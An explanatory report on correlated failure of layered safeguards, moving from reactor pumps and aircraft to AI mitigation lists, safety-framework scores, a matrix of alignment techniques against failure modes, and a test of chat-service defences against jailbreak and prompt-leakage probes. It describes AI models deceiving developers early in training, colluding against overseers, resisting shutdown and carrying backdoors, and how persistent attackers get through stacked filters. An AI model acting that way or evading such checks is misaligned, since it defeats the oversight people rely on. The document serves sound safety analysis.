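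The value of $\alpha_2$ also depends on the cause of the failure. For the same motor-driven pumps, it is 0.0152 for design faults and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as heat, vibration or debris. Reactor owners have argued that the NRC should use these separate figures when it assesses an actual failure. If heat disabled one pump, they say, the NRC should leave design faults out of its estimate of the chance that the pump's twin was also about to fail. Ma and colleagues accept that separate figures could describe such a case better, but they prefer figures for each type of component because the database's categories of cause often do not match the fault that the NRC is assessing, and each category mixes different kinds of equipment.

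Common-cause failures have also become rarer. The database has 164 for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020, a fall of about 90% in the yearly rate. Only 2 of the 13 were complete failures of a group. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves analysts with less evidence, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shared failure in digital control systems. Several copies of the same software can fail together, as identical pumps might, or one digital system can fail and disable all the equipment it controls. They recommend showing the second kind explicitly in the model instead of accounting for it with a parameter. By the same reasoning, the language model that serves both the shop's filter and its assistant should appear in a fault tree as one event under two branches.

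### How aircraft designers look for shared causes

Aircraft designers focus more on finding shared causes of failure than on estimating how common they are. ARP4761, a set of guidelines that the standards body SAE International first published in 1996, divides common cause analysis into three parts, by location, outside event and design.

In the search by location, called zonal safety analysis, engineers divide the aircraft into zones, such as a wheel bay or an equipment compartment. They examine everything in each zone, first on drawings and later on the aircraft. They ask whether a fault in one system could damage another nearby, such as a pipe leaking onto wiring, and whether a mechanic working in the zone could disturb both. Engineers examining Browns Ferry in a similar way would have had to ask why cables from both trains ran through one room.

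Particular risks analysis starts from events outside the systems being analysed, such as a bird strike, lightning, a burst tyre or a disintegrating engine. Engineers follow each event across the whole aircraft and note everything it could damage, including equipment in different zones.

In July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems to move its flight controls, but all three had parts in the tail, and the engine failure drained them all. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached an airport at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, and more than 100 people died.

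Engineers search a design for shared causes of failure using common mode analysis, which starts from the fault tree. Wherever the tree has an AND gate, the safety argument relies on two or more failures being independent. At each AND gate, the engineers check whether the items under it share software, a manufacturing process, a specification or a maintenance procedure. If they do, the designers have to change something or justify the shared feature.

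An auditor can use this last method without failure statistics. The shop's claim that a forged email must fool both the filter and the manager is an AND gate, and checking it would reveal that both depend on the same language model. Like a list of dependencies, the method is worse at finding shared blind spots.

### Estimating β for AI safeguards

The formula for β would work for AI filters and monitors, but there is little data to put into it. Reactor analysts estimate β from 15 years of records on similar equipment. AI developers often replace the model behind a safeguard within months, and records from the old model may not apply to the new one. A filter that lets a forged email through may also leave no sign of the failure, whereas a pump that fails to start is easy to notice. Attackers who choose their inputs make the situation worse, because they can concentrate on whatever gets past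 both safeguards.

A value of β borrowed from reactors would have no evidence behind it for AI safeguards. The figures for pumps do not apply even to strainers in the same plant. A better approach is to test both safeguards on the same cases, as researchers have done with independently written programs and with AI judges.

Until someone has run such a test, an auditor can try several values of β and see whether the conclusion changes. The table applies the formula to two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01, like the pumps, and then to two that each fail with probability 0.1, like the shop's filter and manager.

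| Assumed β | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 100 | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.053 |

If β is 0.5, joint failure is 50 times as likely as it would be under independence for the reliable pair, but only about 5 times as likely for the weaker pair. Claiming that two good safeguards achieve very high reliability therefore requires especially strong evidence that they do not fail together.

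The shop can use the table to decide whether it needs a test. If it would accept 6 in 100 forged emails getting through, it needs a test only if it suspects that β is above 0.5. If its limit is 2 in 100, the filter and the manager are good enough only if β is below about 0.12, and the shop cannot know that without testing both on the same forgeries.

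## Published lists of AI safeguards and the risks they leave unmapped

Auditors of AI systems have no database of past failures like the one reactor analysts use, but they can consult many published lists of safeguards. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful, from 13 such documents dated 2023 to 2025. Many of the mitigations are listed without the risk they address, so an auditor cannot tell from the list which risks remain uncovered.

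### Sorting 831 mitigations

The researchers picked widely discussed documents instead of searching systematically. They tried using language models to extract the mitigations, but the output sometimes contained invented or merged entries and left others out, so people did the extraction. The researchers grouped the entries from four documents into a draft scheme and revised it three times, testing each version on a new document. The final scheme has four categories and 23 subcategories.

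| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | |

Most of these entries could not serve as columns in a coverage matrix. A board committee or a published risk report is not a barrier by Sklet's test, because it does not itself interrupt a chain of events. A generous count gives 269 possible barriers, about a third of all entries. It includes the whole technical category and the subcategories for data, access, staged release, monitoring and incident response.

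The counts are also a poor measure of importance. Two documents, from the American standards institute NIST and the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries, so the totals partly reflect how finely those documents divide their advice. Only 9 entries concern model alignment (training a model to follow human values and intentions), but Saeri and colleagues caution that a rarely mentioned measure may still be important or widely used.

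Early on, the researchers tried sorting the mitigations by the risk each one addresses. They instead combined two other schemes, the stage of an AI system's life and whether a measure acts on technology or on people, because this fitted the most entries. The resulting list is tidier, but it lacks the risk categories that a coverage matrix needs as its rows.

### Which documents name the risks

Saeri and colleagues recorded whether each document connects its mitigations to risks:

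- Seven documents, with 539 of the entries, make the connection explicitly. They are the Unified Control Framework, Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue of risk sources, Uuk and colleagues' work on systemic risks, the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety index, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, NIST's generative AI profile, and Barrett and colleagues' standards profile.
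- Two, with 221 entries, do so implicitly, by mentioning a risk in the description of a mitigation. They are the British government's guide to emerging safety processes and Schuett and colleagues' survey of experts.
- Four, with 71 entries, make no connection. They are the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, Casper and colleagues' critique of evidence-based AI policy, and California's Senate Bill 1047.

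The Unified Control Framework, for example, lists a system for validating an AI's alignment as a safeguard against the risk that the AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones. An auditor can start from this pairing, but it supports only the weakest kind of entry in a matrix, because it records just what the safeguard is for and the risk is a broad category that may contain dozens of pathways.

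The combined database records an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation but has no field for the risk, so it omits even these pairings. Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step.

A company can choose one measure from each category on the list and still have almost no protection if someone steals the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). Suppose it chooses identity checks on customers, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, a whistleblowing line and a published description of the model. If a contractor steals the weights, the identity checks and filters are useless, because they protect only the company's own service. The whistleblowing line helps only if a colleague notices the theft and reports it, so the row for stolen weights in a coverage matrix would be almost empty.

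Without a named risk, the company also cannot choose a suitable test. A filter meant to block instructions for making weapons needs different test cases from one meant to catch customers' addresses.

It is sometimes reasonable for a published list not to match safeguards to risks, because a general list cannot show how a particular system could cause harm or which safeguards it needs. Campos and colleagues want each company to work this out for its own systems and set its safeguards accordingly.

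### Entries too broad for any cell

Two of the 16 unclassified entries describe safety culture. One covers policies that foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset, and the other covers top managers expressing values and guiding employees on safety. Neither fits any cell, because culture affects how carefully people run every safeguard. An auditor could instead record safety culture as a dependency, since careless management could weaken several safeguards at once.

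Another entry is that developers should apply risk controls throughout an AI system's life, such as auditing, staged release and red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a system misbehave). A tick beside it would not show which of the three a company had. An entry about sustaining the value of deployed systems does not specify a harm.

One unclassified entry proposes designing models so that modifying them for malicious use is too expensive. It would fit easily into a matrix because the pathway clearly begins when someone obtains a model and retrains it to do harm.

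More often, the documents use the same term but differ on what it includes. All 13 refer to risk management, for example, and the researchers placed 125 entries under it. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

### What organisations did after real incidents

Guidance documents contain recommendations for companies. To see how organisations actually respond when something goes wrong, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, gathered 9,705 news articles from three public collections of AI incidents. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the reported responses, and the final analysis covered 6,893 articles. The model then drafted categories from batches of 2,000 incidents, and the researchers compared the categories by hand with Saeri and colleagues'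 scheme.

They found nine kinds of response that the scheme lacked:

- removing or disabling a system's features, and pausing or limiting its use in certain places or situations;
- action by courts or the police, and action by regulators;
- compensation and other financial measures, and exclusion from markets;
- denial of responsibility;
- investigation of the incident;
- training and support for staff, users and the public.

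Air Canada, for instance, suspended its chatbot after an incident that left the airline owing a refund of $482.

GPT-5-mini next gave each set of responses up to five labels, for a total of 23,994. The new subcategories account for 9,629 of them, or 40%. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion, which is 9,629 divided by the other 14,365 labels. They reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts and adjusted their instructions until they were satisfied with the labels, but they give no error rate.

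Not all of these responses are safeguards. Removing a feature can limit harm, although Saeri and colleagues had already listed emergency shutdown under incident response. A lawsuit comes too late to stop the failure that caused it, but fear of being sued may make other companies more careful. Denial protects only the company, and Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a way to limit liability. Lawsuits and apologies may also be overrepresented in news reports, because reporters can see them more easily than a quiet repair.

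Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any of the responses worked, although their title suggests they did. Their taxonomy is organised by kind of response, so an auditor could use it to add a few columns to an audit table, but no rows.

### Causal pathways in companies' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models are well placed to list the risks that safeguards should be mapped to. Twelve of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many frameworks describe threat modelling, the study of how an AI system could contribute to a harm. An outside auditor also needs to see the results of that modelling.

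Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers risk modelling, working out step by step how a risk could become a harm. Publishing the risk models counts for 40% of the risk modelling score, the method for another 40% and outside validation for 20%. Scores for risk modelling range from 4% to 41%, with a median of 13.5%.

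The table shows each company's score for risk modelling and for the part that concerns publication. The last column covers security measures, which protect a model from theft.

| Company | Risk modelling | Publishing risk models | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| G42 | 15% | 10% | 34% |
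| NVIDIA | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 11% | 10% | 74% |
| Cohere | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 0% | 49% |
| Magic | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Naver | 4% | 10% | 0% |

Meta describes a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, with examples of the AI capabilities that would make it possible. xAI divides one weapons scenario into five steps, an approach that Stelling and colleagues consider the best practice in the industry. An auditor could use these scenarios as the rows of a table and identify which safeguard acts at each step.

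Meta and xAI describe risk scenarios but few security measures to address them. Amazon and Microsoft describe the most detailed security measures but include little risk modelling. All four list safeguards against misuse without specifying which ones apply at which level of capability. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for using risk modelling to show that its safeguards keep risk tolerable. No other company scored above 25%.

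These scores measure written commitments. A company may have better risk models than it publishes, and it has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. It may also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Stelling and colleagues also had a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

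It is unclear whether the frameworks revised in 2026 do better on risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company replaced on 24 February 2026. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version drops the commitment to pause unilaterally.

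In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that companies still lacked transparent threat modelling. The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Fuller frameworks do not necessarily contain more causal pathways, and checking whether these do would require scoring the new versions on the same criteria.

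Revision can also weaken a framework. Between February and August 2025, xAI removed a commitment to have outside testers check its safeguards.

### The case for checklists

A small company could compare its safeguards with Saeri and colleagues' 23 subcategories in an afternoon, without anyone who knows how to draw a fault tree. A published list can also suggest safeguards that the company has never considered. The shop with the refund assistant, for example, had no safeguard on outgoing email. Saeri and colleagues' examples include filters on both inputs and outputs, so the shop's owner might notice that the output filter was missing. The owner could then add a column to the matrix, but would still need to test whether an output filter can recognise an address that belongs to a different customer.

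Lists also make it easy to see when a company departs from common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found measures to secure model weights in 11 policies and capability thresholds in nine. A company that left out weight security would have to explain why, since nearly all its competitors include it.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had published on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by copying what others have already published. The gap is largest for governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which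 AI companies could use as models.

Copying other companies' best provisions helps much less where the whole industry is weak. For risk modelling, the best published provisions combined would score 49%, only 8 percentage points above Meta's score. For finding unidentified risks, nine of the twelve companies scored zero, and the best provisions combined would score only 10%. A checklist based on these companies' current practices would include little about searching for new risks, so a company could complete it and still have no way to find the rows missing from its matrix.

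## Seven alignment techniques checked against seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine what could defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe. They posted the paper in October 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its main result is a table much like a coverage matrix, which they filled in by argument instead of testing. The table lists the techniques against conditions that could make them fail, whereas a coverage matrix would use failure pathways. A condition that defeats many techniques is therefore a possible common cause of failure.

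### The techniques

All seven techniques concern how developers train or design a model:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** People rate a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they preferred.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).** Another AI model does some or all of the rating, following a written set of principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than the supervisor could.
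- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The technique assumes that truth is easier to defend than falsehood.
- **Iterated distillation and amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to do, then trains a new system to match the combined result. Repeating the process should produce more capable systems whose skills all come from human supervision.
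- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI.** This proposed system would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, but would have no goals to pursue.

RLHF is standard for current models. Dung and Mai know of no leading system whose developers used debate or amplification.

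### The conditions that could defeat them

A failure mode, in the paper's definition, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some conditions threaten only one technique. For example, debate would fail if falsehoods were easier to defend than truths. Dung and Mai leave these out and examine seven that several techniques might share:

- **Unwillingness to pay.** Safety can make a system less capable or more expensive, a cost known as the safety tax. If the tax is too high, developers will do without the technique. A ban on anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but few developers would accept it.
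- **Extreme or sudden capability.** AI systems become far more capable than people, or improve in jumps.
- **Early deception.** Early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals, so that they will deploy it or make it more powerful.
- **Collusion.** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their human overseers instead.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Researchers have produced this effect by training models to write insecure code.
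- **Work that is hard to judge.** Evaluating a piece of work is not much easier than doing it, so feedback becomes unreliable.
- **Dangerous generalisation.** A model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere.

In the table, "Fails" means that the condition could defeat the technique, and "Holds" means that it should not.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Amplification | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
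|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to pay | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Extreme or sudden capability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Unclear |
| Early deception | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Collusion | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Unclear |
| Emergent misalignment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
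| Work that is hard to judge | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Dangerous generalisation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

### The reasoning behind four cells

RLHF fails under extreme capability because raters cannot judge what they do not understand. When a model makes a claim beyond anyone's knowledge, the raters want to reward it only if the claim is true, but they have no way to tell.

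Debate is rated "Holds" under early deception because an honest debater can expose a dishonest one. Researchers have proved that honest strategies can win, but only under idealised assumptions. The judge also has to follow the argument, and Dung and Mai doubt that people could judge a debate between vastly superior minds. Debate fails under extreme capability and when the debaters collude, so the "Holds" rating is valid only when neither condition is present.

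Developers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities. By then, a model that learned to deceive early on may be able to trick the people examining it.

RLAIF's entry for emergent misalignment is based on an analogy with RLHF. The original experiments mainly used OpenAI's models, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained them with RLAIF. Dung and Mai reason that RLAIF gives a model similar feedback to RLHF and updates it with the same kind of algorithm, so it probably offers no better protection. An auditor would have to record this as an assumption.

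### Which techniques overlap

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, with six failures each. RLHF differs only under collusion, where it does not fail because people give the feedback. Developers usually build a model by training it on a huge body of text and then adjusting its behaviour. All three techniques can be added to this method with few extra resources, and they inherit its weaknesses.

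Scientist AI differs most from these three. The only condition that clearly defeats it is unwillingness to pay, which defeats none of them.

A developer can use the matrix to choose a second technique. Suppose that a company already uses RLHF, which fails under five of the conditions. The next table shows how many of the five would also defeat each possible addition. (Unwillingness to pay does not come into it, because it does not defeat RLHF.)

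| Technique added to RLHF | Conditions that defeat both |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 5 |
| Debate | 4 |
| Representation engineering | 2 |
| Amplification | 1 |
| Scientist AI | 0, with 1 unclear |

The additions at the bottom of this table would help most, but all except representation engineering are hard to combine with RLHF. Amplification relies on a system learning its skills and its good behaviour together, whereas RLHF adjusts a model that already has most of its skills. Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods. Representation engineering needs few resources and works on existing models.

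Scientist AI might be easier to adopt in a smaller role. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a version of it as an independent supervisory model that forecasts the consequences of another system's outputs or actions. The company could then keep its existing model, which might lower the safety tax. But collusion would matter more because one AI would be checking another, and Scientist AI's entry under collusion is "Unclear".

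Dung and Mai recommend that publicly funded projects consider Scientist AI and amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the alignment tax. They recommend that companies find out whether debate works in practice and whether they can combine it with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only one of the seven failure modes that defeats both. They also recommend research on how models generalise from alignment training, because six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

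### Why a weaker technique can be worth more

Ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than any one of them. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the usual circumstances.

The same reasoning applies to people who work with AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) imagines a researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that spots a different but overlapping 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the share of hazards that both miss is

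$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06.$$

Now suppose the laboratory could have a more accurate assistant, which spots 90% of hazards, but the researcher also misses every hazard it misses. Then 10% of hazards get past both. The less accurate assistant is the better choice here, although it makes three times as many mistakes. This holds as long as it catches more than half of the hazards the researcher misses, because the more accurate assistant catches exactly half of them.

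Dung and Mai think that AI development should proceed more cautiously if all the available techniques are likely to fail together. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve. For instance, if AI systems began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

### How far to trust the matrix

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and expect experiments to change it. They chose a sample of techniques and failure modes and left out monitoring, adversarial testing and other controls that operate around a finished model. They consider these controls promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques they chose. A company that uses such controls may have safeguards that are less correlated than those in the matrix.

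Some entries in the table do not match the text. Amplification is listed as holding under early deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Scientist AI is listed as uncertain under extreme capability, but the text says it fails. If amplification is prone to both early deception and collusion, it has four failures instead of two and is no longer among the most robust techniques. The entries for RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation match the text, so the finding that these three overlap is more reliable than any ranking of the alternatives.

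The result also depends on how the conditions are divided. "Extreme or sudden capability" combines two problems. RLHF fails when a model becomes too advanced for people to judge, but the speed of progress does not particularly affect it. Weak-to-strong generalisation is meant to work at any level of capability as long as each generation of AI can supervise the next, but it fails if progress comes in jumps. The two techniques seem to share a weakness in the combined row, but if each problem had its own row, only RLHF would fail in the first and only weak-to-strong generalisation in the second.

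Other rows overlap. The paper's example of RLHF generalising dangerously is a model that learns to pretend to be honest during training, which is very close to early deception. Counting both failure modes makes the techniques that fail under them look worse, and more alike, than counting only one would.

"Holds" can also have two meanings. Representation engineering might prevent emergent misalignment, because emergent misalignment has a known link to patterns inside the model. It also gets "holds" for collusion, but only because collusion is irrelevant to it, and it does nothing to stop debaters from colluding. If it is paired with debate, as suggested, and the debaters collude, the pair is safe only if representation engineering is enough by itself. Dung and Mai argue that no single technique can guarantee safety.

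A shared failure mode is not the same as a measured joint failure. Suppose that early deception has a 1 in 10 chance of arising. When it does, two techniques each fail half the time, independently of each other, and otherwise they never fail. Each technique then fails with probability 0.05, and both fail with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025.$$

This is ten times the 0.0025 expected from multiplying their separate failure rates, but the second technique still halves the risk. If each technique failed only 1 time in 20 under early deception, the joint probability would be 0.00025, a hundred times lower, but the matrix would look the same.

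Dung and Mai do cite one experiment in which techniques failed together. Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "backdoor", a tendency to misbehave only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. The backdoor survived training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF and adversarial training. This shows that techniques can fail together, but not how often they would in a model without a deliberately planted fault. Other researchers have begun to measure correlation between safeguards directly, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test in which all 15 measurable pairs of defences tended to fail together.

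The seven techniques also may not count as separate layers. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all work by changing the weights of one model. A developer who used all three could claim credit for only one layer under the strict rule for storage tanks, which disqualifies any layer that shares a part with another.

### The Swiss cheese picture

Dung and Mai adapt psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents. In their version, each slice is a protection and each hole is a condition in which it fails. If the slices are identical, all the holes line up and extra slices add no protection. If the slices share just one hole, one path through them stays open. They can block every path only if their holes differ.

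The picture is popular in AI safety. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) includes it as a diagram, and *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses it to argue that safety will not come from one brilliant idea.

Critics think the Swiss cheese model oversimplifies how accidents happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes it as an older conception that treats failure as random, and recommends studying how organisations create hazards. At Buncefield, for example, a diagram showing the gauge and high-level switch as separate slices would have missed the contractor they had in common.

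The picture also starts from a system that works until something disturbs it, such as a power station that keeps producing electricity as long as its safeguards stop every accident. But if training has given an AI harmful goals, stopping every accident will not give it good ones. This objection applies most to techniques that try to shape a model's goals, as most of the seven do. Monitoring and restricted access can still be useful when the goals are wrong, because they limit what the model can do.

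### The dispute over defence in depth

The most serious objection is that an intelligent attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, can study every layer and aim for the weak points. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker could get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no collection of consumer security software will keep out a state with advanced tools, so one very strong layer would be better.

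A small calculation shows both the force of this objection and its limits. Suppose that two independent filters each miss 1 attack in 10, so that 1 in 100 gets past both. If an attacker tries 100 different attacks, each with that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A persistent attacker will probably get through the stack, even though it looked 99% effective. A third independent filter of the same quality would cut the attacker's chance of success to about 10%. Barring the attacker after three blocked attempts would cut it to about 3%, even with only two filters, if the bar works. An attacker who learned from each failure would have a higher chance of success than these estimates.

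Delay, detection and added difficulty are therefore good reasons to have several layers. OscarD accepts this and gives the example of a border outpost, which cannot stop an army but can slow it down and warn the main force. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar case for using different models to check an agent's actions. The models may share a hidden weakness, but more things have to go wrong before a harmful action passes unnoticed. The paper calls this "risk reduction, not proof of trustworthiness".

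These benefits are smaller if the adversary is the AI itself. A deceptive model may behave well until it expects to succeed, leaving no blocked attempts to notice. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that a powerful enough AI might break every defence at once, but argues that the AI would not know exactly which defences were in place. That advantage shrinks when developers publish descriptions of their safeguards, because future models may learn about them in training. Yet outside auditors need such descriptions to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

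Extra layers also make a system more complicated. They can interfere with one another and make the defences harder to understand as a whole. OscarD would prefer to show that a superhuman AI was safe with one strong argument that people could check step by step, rather than with many weaker ones. But such arguments are hard to find, and even a convincing one may contain a mistake, which is a reason to keep other defences.

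Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one can fail, and do not treat defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replied that money is limited, so somebody has to choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests making that choice according to an action's possible consequences, with stronger authorisation and checks that share fewer failure modes when those consequences are greater. The rule has to allow for urgent cases, in which waiting for another check could cause harm.

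## Which defence closes which threat in a language-model application

Dung and Mai filled in their table of alignment techniques by argument, and a June 2026 preprint fills in a similar one by experiment. A researcher working alone built four versions of a simple chat service, gave each a different set of defences and sent all four the same test attacks. The researcher calls this arrangement a defence lattice. Comparing the versions shows which defences stop which attacks and how one safeguard can hide a gap in another.

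### Four targets and 17 probes

The test attacks, called probes, fall into five categories:

- jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its rules (6 probes);
- sensitive information disclosure, which tries to extract private data or secret keys (3);
- excessive agency, which here means looking for tools that the service exposes to anyone, such as one that deletes records (3);
- system-prompt leakage, which tries to extract the developer's hidden instructions to the model (2);
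- unbounded consumption, which tries to run up the owner's costs (3).

The categories come from the 2025 edition of a list of the ten main security risks to applications built on language models. The security community OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition. It keeps all ten categories but reorders eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

The first target has no defences. The second has only a refusal filter, which rejects messages containing certain phrases. The third has only budget controls, which cap the length of replies, allow only approved models and limit each network address to five requests a second. The fourth has the filter and the budget controls, plus required authentication for reading the list of tools and a scrubber that removes credentials and personal data from replies.

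An automated scanner sent the probes to each target and recorded a finding whenever it detected a successful attack. One probe can produce several findings. The researcher ran the whole test ten times on each target, and each target's counts were the same every time.

| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
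| Sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System-prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

### Attribution by removing defences

The researcher removed defences and recorded which attacks succeeded again, because testing only the fully defended target would have shown zero findings without showing which defence prevented them. With only the refusal filter left, jailbreaks and system-prompt leakage stayed at zero, while the other three categories returned to their undefended levels. The filter therefore prevents 15 of the 40 findings. A company that installed only this filter could not accurately claim to cover the OWASP list, since the other 25 findings would remain.

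Excessive agency reappears when either the filter or the budget controls are the only defence. The preprint concludes that closing it requires the full stack, but fewer defences may be enough. The excessive-agency probes look for exposed tools, which authentication on the tool list protects, so authentication alone might well have stopped them. The lattice does not test this, because no target has authentication as its only defence. Testing every combination of the four defences would take 16 targets, and the number doubles with each defence added.

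A single total for the whole scan would have hidden most of this by suggesting that the defences solved about half the problem. The scanner also looks for ordinary web vulnerabilities, which the defences were never meant to address. With those included, its findings fell from 78 on the undefended target to 37 on the fully defended one. All 37 remaining findings were of the ordinary kind, and most were false alarms triggered by the wording of the target's refusals.

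### How the rate limit hid three gaps

The budget controls removed more findings in total than the filter, 34 compared with 15, but they consist of a length cap, a list of approved models and a rate limit, none of which can detect a jailbreak. Before the runs, the researcher predicted which of the 20 cells would contain findings, and 17 predictions were right. The three wrong predictions were all for the target with only budget controls, where the researcher expected jailbreaks, sensitive information disclosure and system-prompt leakage to succeed, but they did not.

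The rate limit was responsible. The scanner sent its probes one after another from a single address, and some probes consist of several requests, including a consumption probe that sends a burst of ten. Once the scanner had used up its five requests, the target rejected whatever came next, regardless of content. This stopped the attempts to extract sensitive information before they reached the leak. It also stopped jailbreaks that happened to be next in the queue, although a jailbreak on its own needs only one request.

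The preprint counts these three cells as false negatives because the researcher expected the scanner to report findings there and it reported none. The scanner's recall is therefore 0.75, since it reported findings in 9 of the 12 cells where the researcher expected them. The researcher argues that the scanner made no mistake, because the attacks did not succeed, and that raising the recall would mean reporting attacks that never happened.

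That is a fair defence of the scanner, but an auditor needs to know what the budget controls would stop in ordinary use. Someone who sends a single jailbreak will never reach the rate limit, so the zero for jailbreaks results from how the test was run. The zero for sensitive information is a little more meaningful, because those probes need several requests and a limit can interrupt them. But the limit depends only on how fast requests arrive, regardless of what they ask for.

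This is masking, where one safeguard stops the test before it can reach a gap in another. It could easily happen at the shop with the refund assistant. Suppose the owner tests the manager by sending 20 forged $800 claims in one afternoon. The daily cap lets the first payment through and blocks the other 19. The owner sees that 19 of the 20 forgeries failed and concludes that the manager is careful, but the manager may have approved all of them.

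### What returns when the limit goes

The preprint gives the example of an owner who later removes the rate limit to serve heavy users. On the budget-only target, no other defence acts against the three masked categories, which produced 24 findings on the undefended target. All 24 should return, taking the total from 6 to at least 30. The burst probe should also succeed again, but the length cap and the list of approved models would still stop the other two consumption probes. These figures are predictions, because the researcher did not test a target with the limit removed.

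Without the masked cells, the budget controls account for only the 10 consumption findings. They then rank below the refusal filter, although they ranked above it in the totals.

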